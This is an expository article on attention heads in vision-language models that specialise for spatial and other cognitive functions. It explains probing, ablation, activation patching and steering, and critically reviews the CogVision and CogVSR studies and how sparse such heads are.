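# Attention heads specialised for spatial and other cognitive functions in vision-language models: how sparse they are and what ablation shows

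## How a vision-language model answers a question about an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text and produces text. It can describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about where objects are in a scene. A VLM contains hundreds of small units called attention heads, which move information from one part of the input to another. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups reported that a small share of these heads specialises in functions such as recognising objects, recalling facts or working out spatial relations, and that switching those heads off or amplifying them changes the model's answers.

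### From patches to an answer

In *Attention in Space*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the question "Is the dog facing the horse?" as an example of a simple spatial problem that VLMs still struggle with. In their picture, the horse is on the left and the dog is on the right with its head pointing left, so the answer is yes. The task is to recognise the two animals, place them relative to each other, find the dog's orientation and check whether it points at the horse.

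Most vision-language models (VLMs) have the same three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a projector converts those vectors into a format the language decoder can use, and the decoder processes them together with the words of the question and writes the answer.

The encoder first cuts the image into small squares called patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, an image of 896 × 896 pixels yields a grid of 64 × 64 patches, or 4,096, each 14 pixels on a side. The encoder computes a vector for every patch. Averaging neighbouring vectors then shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, and a linear projection gives the resulting 256 vectors the width the decoder requires. These are the visual tokens. Each one corresponds to a square of 56 × 56 pixels, but the encoder mixes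 information between patches, so the token over the dog's ear can also contain information about the horse.

In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, a two-layer network merges the features of four adjacent patches into one visual token (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same arrangement in that model's successor, where the number of visual tokens varies with the size of the image.

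The question is also converted to tokens, with one vector for each word or piece of a word. The decoder receives the patch and text vectors as a single sequence and handles the patch vectors like those of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for Qwen2.5-VL. The decoder's layers (34 in Gemma3-4B) then run in order, each updating every token's vector.

A mask prevents text tokens from drawing on anything later in the sequence. If the image comes before the question, the decoder also computes the visual tokens without access to the question. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) note in *Who Is Left of Whom?* that swapping the two objects' names in the question therefore leaves the visual tokens unchanged. Attention heads have to carry the information about the dog and the horse to the question tokens, because no other part of the decoder can.

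After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. If "yes" scores higher than "no", it answers yes. Researchers often track the difference between the two logits instead of the answer, because the difference can change a lot before the answer flips.

### What one attention head does

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a head as a device for moving information: it reads from the vector of one token and writes to the vector of another. For every token the head computes three short vectors, using matrices that the model learned in training. These are the query, the key and the value. The match between the current token's query and another token's key determines how strongly the head reads from that other token. The value determines what it copies from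 there. For all tokens at once, the computation is

$$\text{head} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_h$ is their length. $M$ is the mask, which sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive weights that add up to one.

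A small invented example has three tokens: a visual token over the dog's head, a visual token over the horse's head, and the text token "facing", whose vector the attention head is about to update. Queries, keys and values are single numbers here, so $d_h = 1$ (64 or 128 is more usual). The query of "facing" is 2. Each visual token's value is +1 if its animal faces left and −1 if it faces right.

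| Token | Key | Query × key | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog's head | 1 | 2 | 0.665 | +1 | +0.665 |
| horse's head | 0.5 | 1 | 0.245 | −1 | −0.245 |
| "facing" | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are $e^2 = 7.39$, $e^1 = 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, each divided by their total, 11.11, so the first is 0.665. The head's result is the sum of the last column, +0.42, which is mostly the dog's orientation, partly offset by the horse's. If both animals turned round and the keys stayed the same, the head would give each place the same weight, but the result would be −0.42.

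One more matrix, $W_O$, stretches the result $r$ back to full width, and the model adds it to the current token's vector. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. Descriptions of the architecture usually have a layer glue the results of its heads together and multiply them by one big matrix, but they point out that this is the same as letting each head add its own term:

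$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{h} W_O^{h}\, r_i^{h}$$

Because a layer adds its heads' outputs together, a researcher can delete or change one head's output without changing the others in that layer. Heads in later layers take the altered residual stream as input, so their outputs may change as well.

In each layer of the decoder, after the heads, a feed-forward network (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately and adds the result to the stream. An MLP cannot move information between tokens, but it can transform the information that the heads have moved. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had made little progress with them, and called this a major weakness. Much of the work on heads in VLMs also largely leaves out MLPs, so when a study assigns a function to a head, the MLPs around that head may be performing part of it.

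The number of attention heads varies a lot, even among models of similar size. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) gives 272 for the decoder of Gemma3-4B (eight in each of its 34 layers), 832 for Ministral3-3B and 1,152 for InternVL3.5-4B. One per cent of the heads is therefore about three in the first model and nearly twelve in the last. Vision encoders also have heads. The figures in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) imply 432 in Gemma3-4B's encoder, more than in its decoder. Claims about specialised heads nearly always concern the decoder, though, because it processes the image and the question together.

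### Four ways to examine a head

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Given enough outputs of the example head, each paired with the dog's true orientation, a probe would learn that a positive output means left. Probing tests whether a simple classifier can extract a particular piece of information from the activations.

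A successful probe does not show whether the model uses that information. The residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a head writes to a small part of them. If no later head or MLP reads that part, the +0.42 has no effect on the answer, but the probe still finds it. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) reports something close to this in two open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. A linear probe recovered the objects' positions on the ground from the decoder's internal states about as well as from exact pixel measurements. Yet when the models had to draw the same scenes from above, their maps kept only 0.25 and 0.31 of the true ratio of depth to width. Stöhr and colleagues raise a second problem, that the label may come from language rather than the image. If the cups in a set of pictures nearly always stand on tables, a probe can get "on" right from the words "cup" and "table".

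Ablation, which many papers call masking, removes a head's contribution during a run. Zero ablation replaces the +0.42 with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average over many inputs, so the token still receives a typical value, but one that no longer depends on the picture. Stöhr and colleagues prefer the mean because zeros can push the activations outside their normal range, and accuracy may then fall for reasons unrelated to the head's function. The choice does not always matter much. In *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025), substituting random or average activations in Qwen2.5-VL-3B lowered performance substantially, as masking did. A head or set of heads is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. To test whether a set is sufficient, researchers ablate every other head and check whether the behaviour survives.

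Activation patching needs two runs of the model. For example, a researcher asks whether the dog is facing the horse, first about a picture where it is, then about one where it faces away. The researcher stores an attention head's output from the first run and inserts it into the second. If the answer changes from no to yes, the head carries information that separates the two pictures. That information must come from the image, since the wording is identical in both runs. Patching is a narrower test than ablation. Ablating a head that only keeps the output to a yes or no would ruin the answers, but patching it would change nothing, because its output is the same in both runs.

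Steering, which some papers call positive intervention, changes a head's output during a run to strengthen a behaviour without retraining the model. The simplest method adds the same fixed amount for every input. Another enlarges the head's deviation from its average. Doubling the deviation, for example, turns +0.42 into +0.84 and −0.42 into −0.84. Steering tests whether changing the head's output can improve the model's behaviour. A gain in accuracy does not prove that the model relied on the head before steering, because a large enough change might produce the right answer through a mechanism that normally contributes little.

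### Why researchers turned to spatial questions

Questions about left and right suit this kind of experiment because swapping two objects reverses the correct answer but changes little else in the picture. VLMs have also been surprisingly bad at answering them. For *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) built TableTest, a set of rendered images of household objects on a table, including 4,032 images of two objects side by side. They tested three open models (InstructBLIP, Idefics2 and Llama 3.2) after checking that each could name the single objects at least 96% of the time.

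Khemlani and colleagues then asked about the same scenes in logically equivalent ways. With object A on the left, "Is A to the left of, or to the right of B?" drew 89% correct answers, pooled over the three models. Swapping the two options lowered that to 66%. When the question named B first, accuracy was 70% for left-then-right and 88% for right-then-left. Accuracy was therefore higher whenever the correct option came first. This effect remains unexplained, but the models do not seem to be simply repeating the first option they are given. When the researchers added an irrelevant option, "inside of", accuracy was 74% with it first and 71% with it last.

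However, the pooled numbers average over large differences between models. Llama 3.2 got 98% of these questions right regardless of order, while InstructBLIP was at chance. In a fill-in-the-blank task ("The blender is to the ___ of the cupcake"), naming the objects in reverse order lowered pooled accuracy from 81% to 60%. The entire drop came from InstructBLIP, which fell from 92% to 12%, while Idefics2 improved and Llama 3.2 did not change. No model was reliable on every task. When the task was to pick a relation that does *not* hold, all three scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

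Song and colleagues tested ten VLMs in 2026, and five of them made no mistakes on simple synthetic scenes, even when the objects changed places or roles. Photographs were harder. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.9% of single questions correctly, but it answered both questions in a pair correctly only 78.3% of the time when the objects swapped places, and 81.0% when the question reversed their roles. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same relation regardless of which object the question asked about in 93% of its left-right errors, compared with 63% of its correct answers, which is consistent with a general preference for "left".

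The strongest current models no longer have much trouble with simple left-right questions. In *FlowBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked where an object in a real tabletop scene would be after an imagined movement. GPT-6 Astra scored 95% on the left-right questions and people scored 86.7%, while the open model InternVL3.5-8B scored 42.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for questions about real rooms. When given the right views, Claude Opus 5.5 (85.6%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (89.7%) did at least as well as the human reference (82.5%), while LLaVA-OneVision-7B (28.4%) did barely better than guessing.

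Frontier models still make many errors on other spatial tasks. In half the scenes in Dan's benchmark, the flat picture suggests the wrong answer, for instance because a cube looks too wide for a gap that is only farther away. With reasoning set to low, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 scored between 76 and 86% overall. At the middle difficulty level, GPT-5.5 was right on 96% of items where the picture suggested the correct answer and 61% where it suggested the wrong one. When given the objects' ground coordinates and a definition of each relation, all three models answered 99 to 100% correctly, so their errors come from extracting the layout from the picture, not from reasoning about it. In *Same Space or Not* (2026), which tests finding a contradiction across four views of a scene, people scored 83.3% and GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 39.7%.

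Outside researchers cannot experiment on the heads of these closed models, because probing, ablation, patching and steering all require access to the activations. Patching every head in turn also takes more compute as the number of heads grows, which is why Stöhr and colleagues chose models of three and four billion parameters. Ma and colleagues studied models of up to 90 billion parameters, but most had 11 billion or fewer. Scores before steering vary even among the small models. On the direction questions of Stöhr and colleagues, Gemma3-4B averaged 69.4%, Ministral3-3B 85% and InternVL3.5-4B 96.5%.

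## How a probe assigns a function to a head

Training a probe to predict the dog's orientation is straightforward because each picture has a known correct answer. But assigning a function such as object recognition to a head requires labels for what the model has to do to answer. To get these labels, three papers from 2025 and 2026 split questions into small steps and tag each step with the mental skill a person would need for it. They then look for attention heads whose outputs predict the tag. Xueqi Ma, Yanbei Jiang, Sarah Erfani and James Bailey of the University of Melbourne co-wrote all three.

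The first paper in the series, *Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), studied models that read only text. It introduced CogQA, a dataset of 570 questions split into 3,402 subquestions, which are labelled by cognitive function. One question asks for the price of an $80 newspaper subscription after a 45% discount. Finding the normal price in the question is labelled retrieval, and working out that the discount is $36 is labelled mathematical calculation. The other six labels are knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making.

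In December 2025, *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* extended the approach to VLMs with the CogVision dataset. *Attention in Space* (Ma et al.), the source of the dog-and-horse example, followed in March 2026 with CogVSR (Cognitive Vision Spatial Reasoning).

### Splitting questions into labelled steps

CogVision starts with 2,000 questions from nine benchmarks, mostly on mathematics, science and common sense. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received each question and its correct answer, and wrote out a line of reasoning that led to the answer. In response to a second prompt, it broke that reasoning into subquestions, each with a short answer and one label. For CogVSR, OpenAI's o4-mini did the same with 1,600 questions, 400 from each of four spatial benchmarks: Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), SpatialEval, 3DSRBench and Spatial457. These cover simple judgements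 of position and orientation, as well as occlusion, counting, path planning and mazes.

Three annotators with backgrounds in linguistics or cognitive science then checked the results. They discarded a question if any annotator judged fewer than 60% of its subquestions valid, or if at least two rejected the same subquestion in more than 40% of cases. They also checked every label and reassigned the ones they disagreed about. This removed nearly 30% of the original questions from each dataset, leaving 1,409 questions and 5,744 subquestions in CogVision, and 1,142 questions and 3,759 subquestions in CogVSR.

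Neither paper reports how often the annotators disagreed about the labels, which would show whether people can reliably tell the functions apart. The CogVision paper does report that when OpenAI's o3 model rechecked the answers, it disagreed with GPT-4.1 on 38.78% of them, and a single annotator settled each case.

The dog-and-horse question has five steps in CogVSR:

| Step | Subquestion | Answer | Label |
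|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which animals does the picture show? | Dog and horse | High-level visual perception |
| 2 | Where is the dog relative to the horse? | Dog on the right, horse on the left | Spatial perception; high-level visual perception |
| 3 | Which way does the dog's head point? | Left | Spatial perception; high-level visual perception |
| 4 | Does that direction point towards the horse? | Yes | Relational reasoning |
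| 5 | Is "The dog is facing the horse" true or false? | True | Decision-making |

Steps 2 and 3 have two labels because finding the dog's position also requires recognising the dog. CogVision allows only the dominant label for each subquestion.

Both visual datasets use eight functions, but the lists are different:

| Kind of step | CogVision | CogVSR |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, shape, size | Low-level visual reception (also position) | Low-level visual perception |
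| Objects, patterns, scenes | High-level visual reception (also spatial arrangement) | High-level visual perception |
| Positions, orientations, distances | (no separate label) | Spatial perception |
| Comparing objects or concepts | (no separate label) | Relational reasoning |
| Stored knowledge | Visual knowledge recall; language knowledge recall | Knowledge recall |
| Finding and understanding information | Language information extraction and understanding | Language information extraction and understanding |
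| Counting and arithmetic | Math reasoning | Math reasoning |
| Deriving what is not stated | Inference | (no separate label) |
| Choosing an answer | Decision-making | Decision-making |

CogVision classes an object's position as a low-level feature and puts relationships between objects under high-level reception, along with object recognition, so it cannot identify a head as specifically spatial. CogVSR separates the spatial steps, but its definition of relational reasoning extends beyond space to comparisons such as larger versus smaller and cause versus effect.

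Some labels also look debatable. In one CogVSR example, "How many planes are located to the left of the big blue car?" is labelled math reasoning, although answering it requires judging left and right. In another, counting the rabbits in one row of a grid is labelled high-level visual perception, and only adding up the rows is labelled math reasoning. A probe for spatial perception is therefore trained to classify some steps that require spatial perception as other functions.

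### What goes into the probe

The researchers give the VLM the image, the main question, all earlier subquestions with their answers, and the current subquestion. As the model generates its answer, they record what every head adds to the residual stream at each token.

Many of those tokens are filler, so another language model picks out the words that carry the meaning. Qwen3-30B did this for CogVision and Gemini 2.5 Flash for CogVSR. From "The blue item is a fire hydrant", Qwen3-30B picked "fire" and "hydrant". If $a_{l,m}(t)$ is the output of head $m$ in layer $l$ at token $t$, and $T$ is the set of $k$ key tokens, the head's average output is

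$$\bar{a}_{l,m} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t\in T} a_{l,m}(t)$$

The CogVision examples show up to five key tokens. For CogVSR, the main text sets $k$ to 3, but one sample in the appendix lists five.

Earlier work had suggested that functions vary with depth in the network, so the researchers also give the probe some information about the layer. They average the outputs of all $M$ heads in the layer and append the result to each head's own vector:

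$$\bar{a}_l = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bar{a}_{l,m}, \qquad z_{l,m} = [\,\bar{a}_{l,m} \,;\, \bar{a}_l\,]$$

The semicolon means that one list of numbers follows the other, so the vector doubles in length. Its second half is identical for every head in the layer.

Both visual studies keep only the subquestions that the model answers correctly, because a wrong answer may mean the model never performed the function. *Cognitive Mirrors* kept the wrong answers and lists this as a limitation. The filter is sensible, but a model can still guess the right answer to a yes-or-no step like step 4. The filter also removes the most examples where a model is weakest. InternVL3-2B answers only about 61% of CogVSR's spatial perception steps correctly, so filtering would remove about 39% of those examples.

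### One classifier per head, or one for all

CogVision trains a separate probe for every combination of head and function. A decoder with 272 heads, like that of Gemma3-4B, would need 2,176 of them. Each probe has a vector of weights $\theta$, multiplies the head's vector $z$ by it entry by entry, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p_\theta(z) = \text{sigmoid}(\langle\theta, z\rangle) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\langle\theta, z\rangle}}$$

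A result above 0.5 means the probe predicts the function. The positive examples come from subquestions labelled with the function, and an equal number of negative examples come from the other seven functions, so guessing would be right half the time. The head's importance score is the probe's accuracy. Training and test examples come from different main questions, so steps of the same problem never appear in both sets.

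CogVSR returns to the method of *Cognitive Mirrors* and trains one classifier on all heads at once. A linear projection shrinks each head's vector to 64 numbers. The classifier joins these into one vector and passes it through a hidden layer of 512 units to produce a logit for each of the eight functions. Its accuracy on the test questions ranged from 75.9% for InternVL3-8B to 89.6% for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. The most common label, spatial perception, makes up 27% of the data, so the classifier does far better than it would by always guessing the same function.

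However, that accuracy belongs to the whole classifier. To divide the credit among the heads, Ma and colleagues use a technique known as gradient times activation. The importance of head $j$ for function $c$ is

$$I_{c,j} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_j\cdot\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial z_j}\right]$$

where $s_c$ is the classifier's logit for the function, $z_j$ is the head's input to the classifier, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. The fraction is the gradient, which measures how quickly the logit changes when the input changes. Suppose the input is the single number 0.42 and the logit rises by 3 for every unit of increase. The head then contributes 3 × 0.42 = 1.26. This is roughly how far the logit would fall if the input were zero.

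The zero in this calculation goes into the classifier. Ablation puts the zero into the VLM, where it may have a quite different effect.

The two scores also treat duplicated information differently. If two heads carry the same signal, CogVision's separate probes give both a high score. A joint classifier needs only one of them and may divide the credit in many ways, because it would have many more weights than training examples. With 272 heads, the hidden layer would receive 17,408 numbers and have about 8.9 million weights, while CogVSR has only 2,969 training subquestions before wrong answers are removed.

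The main text and the appendix also describe the joint classifier differently. The main text describes it as multi-label, so it could assign both spatial perception and high-level perception to step 2, while the appendix describes it as multi-class, which normally means it assigns only one function. The label counts in the appendix add up to almost exactly one per subquestion, which fits the multi-class description better.

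### Does a successful probe identify a function?

The probes in these studies predict what kind of question the model is answering, rather than a fact about the picture such as the dog's orientation. A head can carry information about the kind of question without helping to answer it.

Either method could rank a head as spatial even if it takes nothing from the visual tokens. For example, a head might read only text and add the same vector to the residual stream whenever the question contains "where" or "which way". Its output would separate many spatial subquestions from the others.

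The head from the earlier worked example outputs +0.42 if the dog faces left and −0.42 if it faces right. Suppose its output is close to zero on questions unrelated to orientation. CogVision's probe multiplies the output by a fixed weight, which puts left-facing dogs on one side of 0.5, right-facing dogs on the other, and everything else in the middle. The probe's accuracy is about 50%, so this head fails the test even though it carries the answer, while the head that responds to "where" passes.

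Real heads are less clear-cut than this. Their outputs have many dimensions, and a head that computes orientation may also add a component common to all orientation questions, which a linear probe could detect. CogVSR's hidden layer can in principle respond to large positive or negative values. Even so, both methods give a head a higher score if its output distinguishes spatial questions from other questions, even if that output doesn't depend on where anything is.

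A probe might identify the function from the wording of the answer as well as the question. The probes read the heads at the key words of the answer, and in the published examples those words differ by function: math steps end in numbers, recognition steps in the names of objects, and decision steps in an option letter or "true". A head that responds to numerals could therefore be mislabelled as a math head.

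The order of the steps is another clue to the label. The CogVision paper notes that early subquestions mostly involve extracting information, while later ones need more complex reasoning. Because the prompt includes all the earlier steps, even its length partly predicts the label.

Including the earlier answers causes a particular problem for relational reasoning. By step 4 of the dog example, the prompt already states that the dog is on the right, the horse is on the left and the dog's head points left, so the answer "yes" follows from the text alone. A head that scores highly on steps like this may be combining sentences without using the image.

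The appended layer average makes it even harder to credit an individual head. If a layer's average predicts the function well, every head in that layer scores well, including a head whose output is always zero. Comparing heads within a layer is still informative, but a head's high accuracy could come largely from the other heads.

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ablating the math heads selected using the layer average cut accuracy on math steps to 2%, while ablating those selected without it left accuracy at 85%. The CogVision paper treats this as support for including the average. The difference could also be because the average raises the ranking of all heads in a layer together, and losing much of one layer may do more damage than losing the same number of heads scattered across the network.

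The ranking also depends on the prompt. When the researchers removed the main question or the earlier steps, the maps of important heads changed noticeably, so the researchers concluded that a probe needs the full context. They may be right, since a subquestion such as "Which option is correct?" makes little sense alone. But a head specialised for spatial perception would presumably keep that function when the same spatial question has less text around it. The change could mean that the model solves the step differently, or that the probe was partly detecting the context.

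### The authors' checks

The CogVision paper compares the lengths and vocabulary of the subquestions across the eight functions and finds broad, overlapping distributions, so no function has obviously distinctive wording. This rules out the simplest ways a probe could identify a function from wording, but a combination of words could still give the function away, and the comparison doesn't cover the words of the answers. A stricter check would be to train a classifier on the text alone and compare its accuracy with that of the probes. Ma and colleagues report no wording check for CogVSR.

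The results were also stable in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where training the probes from three random seeds produced virtually identical maps, with a correlation of 1 for all eight functions. This is weak evidence of reliability, because fitting a single sigmoid to fixed data has essentially one best solution, so the starting point should hardly matter. Drawing a new sample of questions would be a harder test. The result also does not carry over to CogVSR's joint classifier, which can settle on many different solutions and has no reported seed check.

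The exact choice of key tokens mattered little in CogVision. Using one, three or five of them gave highly correlated maps, and replacing Qwen3-30B with GPT-5 or Llama 3.3 as the selector changed almost nothing. Using positions other than the key tokens can identify quite different heads. In CogVSR, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 53% after ablating the spatial perception heads found at the key tokens and 83% after ablating those found at the last token.

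In the text-only study, using every token of the answer sometimes identified heads better than using only the key tokens. Ablating the 50 retrieval heads found with every token reduced Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy to 12%, while ablating the 50 found with only the key tokens reduced it to 48%. *Cognitive Mirrors* nevertheless adopted the key tokens, which had done slightly better with 30 heads.

The main evidence for a head's function comes from interventions. Ablating the selected heads usually hurts the answers far more than ablating the same number of random heads, and steering them often brings small gains. This shows that the selected heads, as a group, affect the answers, but it does not settle which function they perform. For example, a head might detect the word "where" and cause later heads to read positions from the image. Removing it would ruin spatial answers even though it handles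 no spatial information itself.

The evidence for the method is also partly circular. The researchers defend using the key tokens and the layer average by pointing out that these settings find the heads whose ablation does the most damage. For CogVSR, the 53% in the comparison of token positions is also the figure in the main ablation results. The heads still matter, but the size of the drop is weaker evidence for the method because the researchers chose the method partly for producing a large drop.

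Another reason for caution is that a head may have functions that a test set does not reveal. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text. One head, which earlier work had identified as computing the width of a line, also had the unrelated behaviours of linking the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and linking the parts of long words. A second head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. It seemed to have a more general role, helping the model repeat relevant content from earlier in the text.

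Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on the full range of data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Their examples are all text, though, and CogVision's nine source benchmarks are more varied than a single narrow task. Even so, a probe limited to eight labels cannot identify a function outside them. *Cognitive Mirrors* acknowledges that its framework assigns one function to each head, although a head may serve several or change function with context.

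### Ranking heads by the words they write

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) ranks heads by the concepts their outputs express, so it needs no labelled questions. The method uses the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each row of this matrix gives the direction for one token, such as "red" or "blue". A head that specialises in colours should write mostly along the directions of colour words.

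To measure this, the researchers collect a head's outputs on many inputs as the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{H}$ and put the directions of the concept's words in a second matrix, $\mathbf{D}$. They then look for weights $\mathbf{W}$ such that

$$\mathbf{H} \approx \mathbf{W}\mathbf{D}$$

An algorithm describes a head's outputs by choosing words one at a time, without training a classifier. At each step it picks the word whose direction best matches what is still unexplained across all the inputs, then recalculates the weights of the chosen words to minimise the remaining error. It typically runs for 50 steps. The head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that the chosen words can reproduce.

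This score would give quite a different result for the dog-orientation head than CogVision's probe would. If +0.42 pushes the model towards "left" and −0.42 pushes it towards "right", the directions of those two words explain the output well in both cases, because the weights can change sign from one picture to the next. The "where" detector would score poorly unless its fixed vector happened to lie along the same directions.

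For VLMs, Basile and colleagues average each head's outputs over the visual tokens. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, datasets with related content shared many of their top heads. The top heads for two digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN, overlapped substantially, as did those for two datasets of satellite and aerial images. Heads selected for digits also mattered for recognising traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. The labels given to heads therefore correspond to functions the model uses across quite different images.

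The interventions were also fairly selective. Reversing the sign of 16 heads removed nearly all colour words from the model's captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. The same intervention also worked for sentiment and quantity words. For each of the three concepts, multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five increased the number of words from that concept by more than 60%. The control used random heads with the same distribution over layers, to check whether any large disturbance to those layers would have the same effect.

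This method has its own limitations for spatial questions. It depends on a good list of words and can detect only information that a head already writes in a form close to the vocabulary. A head that passes coordinates to a later layer in another format would get a low score. Averaging over the visual tokens also discards which patch each output came from, which may be the most important information for a question about where something is.

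## How few heads pass as specialised

Researchers score and rank every head, then decide where to set the cutoff for calling a head specialised. Most papers conclude that such heads are "sparse", but they use the word for three different quantities: the share of heads that score above a threshold, the share that researchers choose to keep for their experiments, and the size of the smallest set of heads whose removal destroys a behaviour.

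The number of heads a model depends on for a behaviour is the size of the smallest set whose removal breaks it. An exhaustive search for that set is infeasible, because a decoder with 784 heads has $2^{784}$ possible sets. Ablating heads from the top of a ranked list until accuracy collapses gives an upper limit, since removing fewer heads might also break the behaviour.

### Counting heads in one model

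Both CogVision and CogVSR cover Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose decoder has 28 layers of 28 heads, or 784 in total. For CogVision, *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* gives the share of heads whose probes are right more than 90% of the time. For CogVSR, Ma and colleagues give the share with an importance score above 0.001. In whole heads, the figures come to:

| Cut | Function | Share | Heads |
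|---|---|---|---|
| CogVision: accuracy above 0.9 | High-level visual reception | about 2% | about 16 |
| | Math reasoning | about 2% | about 16 |
| | Each of the other six | under 1% | at most 7 |
| | All eight together | under 7% | at most 54 |
| CogVision: kept for ablation | Each function | 10% | 78 |
| CogVSR: score above 0.001 | High-level visual perception | about 3% | about 24 |
| | Decision-making | about 3% | about 24 |
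| | Each of the other six, including both spatial functions | under 1% | at most 7 |
| | All eight together | under 9% | at most 70 |

At most 7 heads exceed the 0.9 threshold for low-level visual reception, but the main ablation experiment removes 78, so at least 71 of the removed heads don't pass it. Any damage from the ablation therefore can't be attributed to the high-scoring heads alone.

The number of heads above 90% accuracy is also uncertain, because the test sets are small. CogVision has 92 test subquestions for low-level visual reception, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 71 of them correctly. With an equal number of negative examples, each probe's accuracy is measured on about 142 cases, which gives a standard error of roughly 2.5 percentage points. A head with a true accuracy of 88% would pass the 90% threshold about one time in five. Since at most seven heads pass, chance can noticeably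 change the count.

CogVSR's threshold of 0.001 is harder to interpret. A probe accuracy of 0.9 can be compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing, but CogVSR's importance score, gradient times activation, has no such reference point. Multiplying the classifier's last layer by ten would make every score ten times larger without changing any predictions, so many more heads would exceed 0.001. The 7% and the 9% are therefore not comparable, even though they describe the same model.

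For their ablations, Ma and colleagues sort the scores for each function from highest to lowest and select the heads before the "elbow", where the curve bends from steep to flat. They report that the number of heads selected varies notably between functions. The elbow is less arbitrary than a fixed 10%, but it doesn't show that specialised heads are a separate group. If the scores fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the curve would have a clear bend without any gap between specialised and ordinary heads.

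### Heads with more than one function

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the functional heads serve more than one of CogVision's eight functions. Whether this is more or less than chance depends on the cutoff for counting a head as functional. The CogVision paper defines functional heads as the top 10% for each function, which gives eight sets of 78. If these sets were drawn at random, about a third of the heads in them would belong to more than one set, so an overlap of 18% would be lower than chance and would suggest that the functions use different heads. If the 18% instead refers to heads scoring above 0.9, the overlap expected by chance is only about 3%, and the figure would suggest that some heads are useful for many functions.

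Under the 10% definition, the eight sets also cover a large part of the decoder. They have 624 places in total, and a head can fill more than one. Filling them would take about 276 different heads if every shared head served all eight functions, and about 529 if every shared head served just two. Between a third and two-thirds of all heads would therefore have at least one function, even though each function would be sparse.

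In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (2026), Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig compared two visual tasks more directly: saying whether an object is in a picture, and giving the coordinates of a box around it. They ran LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5-8B on pairs of pictures that differed only in whether an object was present. They then patched one head at a time from the run with the object into the run without it, and measured how much of the difference in the model's predictions this restored. Nearly all heads outside a few layers scored close to zero.

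The ten highest-scoring heads for the yes-or-no question and the ten for the box had only two heads in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. The top 50 for each task shared 20 heads in LLaVA-7B, 15 in LLaVA-13B and 18 in InternVL. The two sets are largely distinct, as Schaumlöffel and colleagues say, but two random sets of 50 would share only about two heads in these models. Ablating the heads that ranked highest for the yes-or-no question also badly reduced the models' ability to locate objects. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model identifies the object before locating its boundaries.

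### Other small sets of visual heads

Several other groups have found small sets of heads that deal with images, without using cognitive labels. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, looked for "localization heads", which attend to the object that a phrase describes. They first measured how much of the last text token's attention goes to the image and discarded heads below a threshold, which was 24% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then measured how scattered the remaining attention is. For each head, they marked the patches that received more attention than average, grouped touching patches into clusters and calculated the spatial entropy:

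$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of the marked patches that belong to cluster $i$. Ten patches in a single cluster give an entropy of 0, a cluster of nine with one stray patch gives 0.33, and ten isolated patches give 2.30. For each of 1,000 image-text pairs, the researchers picked the ten heads with the lowest entropy, then ranked heads by how often each was picked. Using many pairs matters because a compact cluster in any one image may be on the wrong object. Choosing new heads for every image lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy at locating objects from 87.2% to 67.4%.

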